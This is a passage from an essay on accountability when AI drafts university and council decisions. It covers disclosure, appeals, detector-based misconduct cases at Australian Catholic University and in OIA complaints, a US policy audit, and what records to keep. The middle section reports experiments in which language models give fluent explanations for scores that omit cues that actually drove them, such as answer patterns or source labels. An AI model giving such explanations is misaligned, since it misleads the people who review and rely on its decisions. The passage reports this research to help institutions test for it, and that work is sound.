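A university or council could do much the same on a smaller scale. Each duty would belong to one person. One owner would also answer for the tool's use as a whole, check that the decisions fit together and have the power to stop the tool. In a small department one person will have to hold several duties, but the person who chose the tool shouldn't also be the only one who tests it or counts its errors. The owner would answer to the forum first and could then use the records to show who controlled what. This seems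 better than relying on a single owner or on shared duties alone, although no study has compared the three for AI drafts.

A list of approved uses and their owners won't cover uses that nobody approved. It would not have included Copilot at West Midlands Police, where MPs saw evidence that its use was unauthorised. Somebody has to be responsible for looking for such uses, and the head of IT is probably best placed because the network shows which services staff visit. One participant told Lyu and colleagues that council traffic to ChatGPT was growing by well over a thousand users a month.

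## Reasons, records and appeals

A university's internal records may show who controlled each part of a decision, but the applicant in the hypothetical fee case has only the refusal letter. To challenge the refusal properly, the applicant needs to know that an AI system drafted it, why the university thinks its policy requires refusal, and what the officer read and changed. The applicant also needs an appeal to someone who has not adopted the draft.

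### Telling people that AI was used

People who aren't told whether AI was used have to guess. The MBA student who suspected that AI had written their dissertation feedback relied on a detection tool. Kémy Adé's lawyer could question the AI's part in her refusal because the letter disclosed it.

A notice has to be specific enough for the applicant to act on. "We use AI to improve our services" is too vague. An applicant who is told "An AI system summarised your file and drafted this letter, and an officer approved it after reading the summary" knows to ask whether the summary mentioned the employer's letter. A university might be embarrassed to send that sentence, but the embarrassment would come from how little the officer reviewed.

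Williamson cites research suggesting that transparency measures meant to strengthen trust can backfire. That matters if the institution wants to be trusted, but an applicant deciding whether to appeal may need the disclosed information most when it makes the decision look less reliable.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of an AI system's role in certain significant decisions about them, but it covers only uses on the Act's high-risk list, and the duties for those uses don't apply yet. In Britain and the EU, people can also ask an organisation for a copy of their personal data, though they can get only what it has kept. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Nowak* (2017) that an examiner's comments on a script are the candidate's personal data, so a tool's draft mark and comments probably are too.

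### Why AI-written reasons can mislead

Suppose the marking tool writes the mark before the feedback. Once it has produced a 58, that number becomes part of the text it builds on, so it writes feedback to fit a 58. If chance had produced a 62, the feedback would have justified a 62. If the model writes its reasoning first, the mark depends partly on that reasoning. But the mark also depends on everything else in the input, and the reasoning may leave out the part that mattered.

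In a 2023 experiment, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample multiple-choice questions whose right answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A for new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible explanations that did not mention the pattern. *From Scoring to Explanations* (2026) cites this work and notes that researchers had not systematically compared models' explanations of educational scores with established methods for finding which parts of a text influenced a score.

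In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested a task closer to marking. They had language models choose the better of two summaries of a document, one by older software and one by a language model, and explain the choice. The summaries stayed the same, but their source labels were missing, correct, swapped, or replaced with an impressive but meaningless badge. Both the rankings and the explanations shifted with the labels. The researchers also compared explanations where the verdict had not changed, because a model might reach the same verdict and still change its reasons to suit the label.

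An admissions office could use this method by changing only the applicant's surname and running the file several times. If refusals become more or less frequent, the name is affecting the outcome, even though it won't be listed as a reason in any letter. The institution has to run this test because a single applicant can't.

Tapwal and colleagues reduced the problem by making the model work in a fixed order. It first wrote notes on each criterion, with quotations from the source, and could not edit them later. It then scored the summaries using only those notes, and ranked the summaries last. A marking tool could work the same way, and a lecturer could check the quotations against the essay. The fixed order reduces the influence of irrelevant cues, but the notes may still leave out something that affected the mark.

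An AI system's reasons for a score do not prove much by resembling a human marker's. *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (2025) found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet explained essay scores in terms close to those of human raters, which shows that the models can write what a marker would write. *Explainability and Certification of AI-Generated Educational Assessments* (2026) warns that such explanations can be fluent and still inconsistent with the decision they accompany.

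An explanation can be wrong about how the AI produced a draft and still contain a good reason for the decision. If the refusal letter states that nothing excuses the family's absence, the applicant can cite page 31 of the file in reply, however the model arrived at that reason. The university then has to defend the stated reason or withdraw it. AI-written reasons are therefore more useful for testing whether a decision is justified than for finding out what caused it, and they are least useful to someone who suspects bias.

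### What it means to adopt the reasons

The university can defend its stated reason for a decision only if somebody there actually holds that reason. Cofone argues in *Public Institutions Can’t Outsource Their Reasoning* that courts and agencies must still defend the reasoning behind their decisions when they use AI, though AI can make this harder. Before adopting a draft's reasons, an officer should check the facts in them, accept that those facts justify the result, and be ready to answer questions about both. Williamson, drawing on legal research, similarly argues that the AI is still the decision-maker if a person approves its output without challenging it.

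Officials have always signed letters that other people drafted, so it isn't obvious why an AI draft should be different. In *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?*, Pasquale (2025) gives two replies to the comparison with a law clerk who writes a memo for a judge. First, a clerk reasons about a world the clerk has experienced, while a language model predicts tokens. Second, some laws require the decision-maker to engage personally with what people have submitted, whoever prepared the summary.

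The second reply is stronger because it doesn't depend on what language models can or can't understand. It rests on *Tickner v Chapman* (1995), in which an Australian minister had to consider representations about land that Aboriginal women held sacred. The Federal Court held that relying on a summary was not enough, and Justice Kiefel explained that a minister who did so would be considering "someone else's view of them". People had written that summary, so the objection applies to human and AI summaries alike. The ruling also depended on the wording of a particular statute. Pasquale thinks it would be excessive to expect a minister to read every page in a later case with over 700 pages of submissions, but that the minister should still consider the core arguments personally.

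On this view, the fee officer doesn't have to read all forty pages with equal care, but does have to read the applicant's case for an exception. In *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*, Slosser and Olsen (2025) dispute that a system without motives cannot provide a legal explanation. One can accept this and still want an officer to answer for the explanation.

Adoption also affects what happens on appeal. Pasquale describes a plan by Nevada's employment department to have a Google AI service draft rulings on unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and other evidence. The department hoped to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes, with a human referee reviewing each draft. At 240 words a minute, a referee can read about 1,200 words in five minutes, but half an hour of speech at 150 words a minute produces a transcript of 4,500 words.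 A referee who held the hearing would already know the evidence, but one who didn't would not have time to read it. The critics Pasquale cites worry that a court cannot replace the referee's judgement with its own. If the referee signs a draft that misstates a fact, the error may then have the legal weight of a human finding.

### Whether people are any easier to explain

All this may seem to demand more of software than of people. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect that the debate holds AI to an unrealistically high standard because people overestimate how transparent human decisions are. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out their argument in order to reject it:

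1. Opaque AI decision-makers are at least as transparent as human ones.
2. If so, it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent.
3. So the worry is a mistake.

The first premise has some support. A lecturer can say that an essay lacked critical analysis but probably can't say why that made it a 58 and not a 60. Young (2022) reports on experiments by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people demand explanations of algorithms' decisions partly because they wrongly believe they already understand how other people decide.

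Zerilli and colleagues still think a decision tool's output should come with reasons, but of the kind people use to justify their actions to each other, not a description of the tool's internal workings. That seems right for the fee applicant, because a printout of the model's billions of numbers would be useless to them.

Hill objects to the second premise because the worry is that AI is opaque in a different way from people, not that people are transparent. An appeal panel knows that lecturers get tired, dislike some arguments and favour some students, so it knows what to ask. It would be less likely to ask whether a meaningless badge had changed the mark. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* makes the related point that knowing shared social norms helps people understand human decisions even when the decision-maker doesn't explain them. Günther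 and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a higher standard for algorithms, but only in two kinds of situation.

The most practical reply is that comparing a human mind with a model leaves out the institution the person works in. Nobody can inspect a judge's brain, but a judge has training, must give reasons in public, and works under courts that can reverse the decision. *Metarules, Judgment and the Algorithmic Future of Financial Regulation in the UK* gives the example of solicitors, whose clients often take advice without a full account of the reasons. Clients can rely on the advice because solicitors have professional duties and are prepared to explain it if asked.

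This reply counts against an AI system that decides alone, but less clearly against one that drafts decisions, because the officer who adopts the draft is inside the same institution. The institution's checks still work if the officer can explain a refusal and an appeal panel can compare that explanation with the file. If the officer can say only that the tool recommended the refusal, the panel can question the officer but learns nothing about the reasons for it. Institutional checks can also be poor when no AI is involved, so their existence on paper doesn't settle the argument for either side.

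A university can repeat such one-change tests on a model as often as it likes, which it could never do with a lecturer. Requiring these tests sets a higher standard than lecturers face, but one that is much easier to meet.

### Australian Catholic University

The fullest evidence on how people contest AI output in universities concerns software that flags students' work as AI-written. Staff have to decide whether to accept a detector's score, much as they would with a draft decision, and the student has to respond to it.

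Australian Catholic University (ACU) recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged academic misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI, according to internal documents seen by the broadcaster ABC. *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025) reports that a nursing student called Madeleine waited six months for the university to clear her. Her transcript read "results withheld" while she applied for graduate jobs, and she believes this is partly why she missed out on one.

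A detector attributed 84% of a paramedic student's essay to AI. He sent Australian Catholic University dozens of pages of evidence. When he asked for more evidence against him, the university sent him his essay again, without the detector's highlighting. Its integrity officers also asked students for handwritten notes and internet search histories. The deputy vice-chancellor, Tania Broadley, said the university no longer did this.

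Broadley called the ABC's figures "substantially overstated". She said the university had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation, and immediately dismissed any case where the detector was the only evidence. But emails and documents that the ABC obtained indicated that ACU regularly relied on the detector's report alone. Both accounts could be partly true if staff opened cases because of a detector score and investigators later closed them, but the student would still have had to respond in the meantime.

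The two sets of figures are hard to reconcile. If 90% of 6,000 referrals concerned AI, only about 600 concerned anything else. Broadley also said that about half of *confirmed* breaches involved AI. Unless staff reclassified many cases, there were therefore at most about 600 confirmed breaches of each kind, or 1,200 in all. The quarter of referrals that were dismissed would account for another 1,500, which leaves some 3,300 cases neither confirmed nor dismissed. The ABC's total may be too high, as Broadley maintains, or many cases may have ended as "poor academic practice", a lesser finding that ACU lecturers can make themselves. The university would not say how many students it had wrongly accused. That number can't be inferred from the share of cases dismissed, since some guilty students may have been cleared and some innocent ones may not have been.

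ACU (2025) told staff on 12 March that it would switch off the detector from 17 March, initially as a pilot. Lecturers could still report suspected cases but had to provide supporting evidence. Internal documents indicate that the university had known about problems with the tool for more than a year. The supplier, Turnitin, had warned that its reports should not be the only basis for action against a student.

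The University of Melbourne had the same trouble as ACU. Its student union told the student magazine Farrago that many allegations after the detector arrived in 2023 were based solely on the detector's score. The union thinks staff training and reforms in 2025 have improved matters.

### Who has to prove what

In England and Wales, universities must prove misconduct rather than require students to disprove it. The OIA's *Casework note* on AI and misconduct also tells universities to explain the allegation in writing, share all the relevant evidence, including the detector's report, and give clear reasons. They should keep accurate records of meetings so that students can appeal effectively. Asking for notes and drafts is acceptable and can help students show how they worked, but treating a missing draft as proof of guilt is unfair.

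In July 2025 the Office of the Independent Adjudicator published summaries of five complaints from students accused of misusing AI. It upheld two, partly upheld one, rejected one and settled one. The summaries show what an outsider can check, but not how often universities get these cases wrong, because the office chose which ones to publish.

The partly upheld complaint depended on a transcript. After Turnitin flagged an international student's assignment, the student attended a viva, an oral examination. The misconduct panel recorded that the student had admitted using AI to translate and paraphrase. OIA staff read the full transcript and found that the student had described using Google to look up synonyms, because English was not their first language. Without the transcript, the student would have had to dispute the panel's record of their own admission.

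The university had also failed to consider whether the detector might be less reliable for students writing in a second language. Aformeziem (2026), in *Catching the wrong students*, points to a substantial body of research showing that it can be. However, the OIA accepted the separate finding of collusion, because the evidence showed that somebody else had given the student more help than the proofreading rules allowed.

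In one of the upheld complaints, a panel compared an autistic student's essay with earlier work that it had not shown the student, and gave too little explanation for its decision. The OIA reports that the university reconsidered and found no misconduct. In the other complaint, the student saw none of the evidence before the viva, and the university rejected the appeal because "the grounds had not been met". The OIA found no sign that anybody had considered what the student said about using Grammarly, a writing tool.

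The settled case involved false references, which the university treated as strong evidence that the student had used AI. The student produced the correct sources and earlier versions of the essay. According to the OIA, the university acknowledged that its decision lacked detail and offered to start again. Human panels wrote all these inadequate reasons, so replacing an AI draft with a human one would not by itself give students a better explanation.

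The rejected complaint shows that universities can meet the standard. The student admitted in the viva to using AI but had not declared it on the form. The panel considered the admission, draft notes, and written and oral responses, and applied a policy that the university had already pointed out to the student. The OIA found the decision reasonable and the penalty proportionate.

### What American universities publish

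A right to contest a decision is of little use to a student who can't find out how. *The Due Process Deficit*, published by Teleki, Choi and colleagues in June 2026, audited what 79 American universities tell the public about how they govern AI. The sample ranged from large research universities to small liberal arts colleges.

For each university, three paid annotators looked for 11 items on official web pages, spending at most five minutes on each. An item scored 1 if it was clearly present, 0.5 if it was partial, and 0 if it was absent, contradictory or too hard to find. The items covered definitions, citation rules, committees, policy updates, support for teachers and safeguards around AI detectors. All items counted equally, and the maximum score was 33 points. The University of New Hampshire scored highest with 27 points, or 81.82 out of 100. Creighton University and the University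 of Massachusetts Dartmouth scored lowest with 9 points, or 27.27. The median was 60.61.

Universities did better at stating rules and helping teachers than at taking feedback or limiting the use of detectors. Many did not say whether a detector's result was advisory or decisive, what protected students from errors, or what an accused student could do. One university directed its teachers to a detector and repeated the company's claim of at least 99% accuracy. By contrast, Teleki and colleagues cite a 2026 evaluation in which Turnitin's detector classified 61% of 192 texts correctly. Universities that published more AI research did not have noticeably better safeguards.

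The scores are rough. Annotators often disagreed about individual items, and changing the weights of the four groups moved one university by 46 places. The audit also covered only public pages, so it missed rules behind a staff or student login. It may also have missed public rules that a student facing expulsion would find, since that student would probably search for longer than five minutes.

More importantly for AI-drafted decisions, none of the audit's 11 items directly covers whether a student can appeal. The closest item concerns whether a finding of misconduct requires human review and can't rest on a detector alone. A university whose ordinary appeals procedure covers these cases without mentioning AI would get no credit for it. The audit therefore shows that published safeguards for detectors are limited, but it doesn't show that students have no right of appeal. It also doesn't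 cover AI-drafted marks or fee rulings.

### An appeal that starts again

An appeal is a check only if the person hearing it can reach a different decision. The officer who adopted the fee refusal is a poor choice to hear it, and so is a colleague who starts by reading the same summary. The person hearing the appeal should read the file and the applicant's argument, then write down a provisional decision before looking at the draft and the first officer's reasons. Rerunning the file through the same tool, or through another company's, is no substitute, because either could repeat the original mistake.

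Reviewing files only on appeal takes less time than carefully reviewing every file, because most people don't appeal. If 40 of 400 refused applicants appeal, and it takes 35 minutes to read each file and write a decision, the appeals take about 23 hours. But appeals can't replace checks on the drafts, because many people never learn of an error.

The scope for appealing a mark is narrower because an outside body usually can't reconsider academic judgement. The university still can, by giving the essay to a qualified marker who hasn't seen the original mark of 58.

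Plagiarism Today's *Adelphi Student Wins AI Plagiarism Lawsuit* (2026) describes how a student won a lawsuit against an American university that had ignored evidence in the student's favour. It advises other students to concentrate on avoiding accusations, because most could not take a university to court.

### What the record should hold

*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between records *about* a system, such as its test results and training manuals, and records *from* it, which show what happened when people used it. An appeal mainly needs the second kind. For the fee ruling, those records would be the following.

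| What to keep | What it can establish | In the fee case |
|---|---|---|
| The source file as it stood that day | Whether the answer was available | The employer's letter was on page 31 |
| The policy text, standing instructions and model version | What the tool was working from | Last year's policy or this year's |
| The original summary and draft | What the officer had to catch | The summary left out the letter |
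| Which documents the officer opened, and when | Whether the officer could have caught it | The officer opened the summary but not the file |
| The changes between draft and final letter | What the officer contributed | One corrected date |
| The officer's own reasons, written at the time | Why the officer agreed | A sentence on why no exception applied |
| The officer's name, authority and workload | Whether the officer could realistically refuse | One minute a file |
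| The notice, the appeal and the reply | Whether anyone dealt with the applicant's argument | The applicant cited the letter |

The software can record most of this automatically, but the officer has to write the reasons, which are more useful if written before anybody complains. The applicant should get the parts that concern their own case, including the summary and draft. The appeal panel may also need the workload figures, which the applicant would rarely know to request.

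### Cost, privacy and defensive paperwork

Storing records costs little, but writing reasons takes time. At two minutes a file, reasons for 1,000 fee rulings would take 33 hours. That is a fifth of the roughly 167 hours saved in the earlier example by having the tool write the letters. An institution could reasonably ask for reasons only when a decision goes against the applicant.

Privacy is a more serious objection. A complete record holds passports, family details and sometimes medical evidence, and each extra copy increases the risk of losing them. But deleting everything quickly could destroy records needed for an appeal. The EU AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs would be too short for a student in England or Wales, who normally has 12 months after the university's final decision to complain to the OIA. A better rule would restrict access to the record until the last appeal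 deadline has passed, then delete it.

Managers can also use the record to monitor staff. A log that shows an appeal panel that an officer had one minute per file could just as easily be used by a manager to demand faster work. In a survey by Chappidi and colleagues of 100 people who work with algorithmic systems, 23 said employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One described colleagues making mass changes to information to meet performance targets, then reversing them after the audit. Yet 58 said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those considered the changes positive. The respondents had backgrounds in software and mostly had five years' experience or less, so admissions officers may react differently.

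Reviewers who expect to be blamed may write their reasons for the panel rather than the applicant. Longer forms would probably encourage more stock or AI-written reasons that make a quick approval look careful. A university could instead ask reviewers for one sentence answering the applicant's strongest point, which is quicker to write and harder to fake. It could also reserve individual access logs for appeals, audits and investigations of serious errors, and bar managers from using them to set targets.
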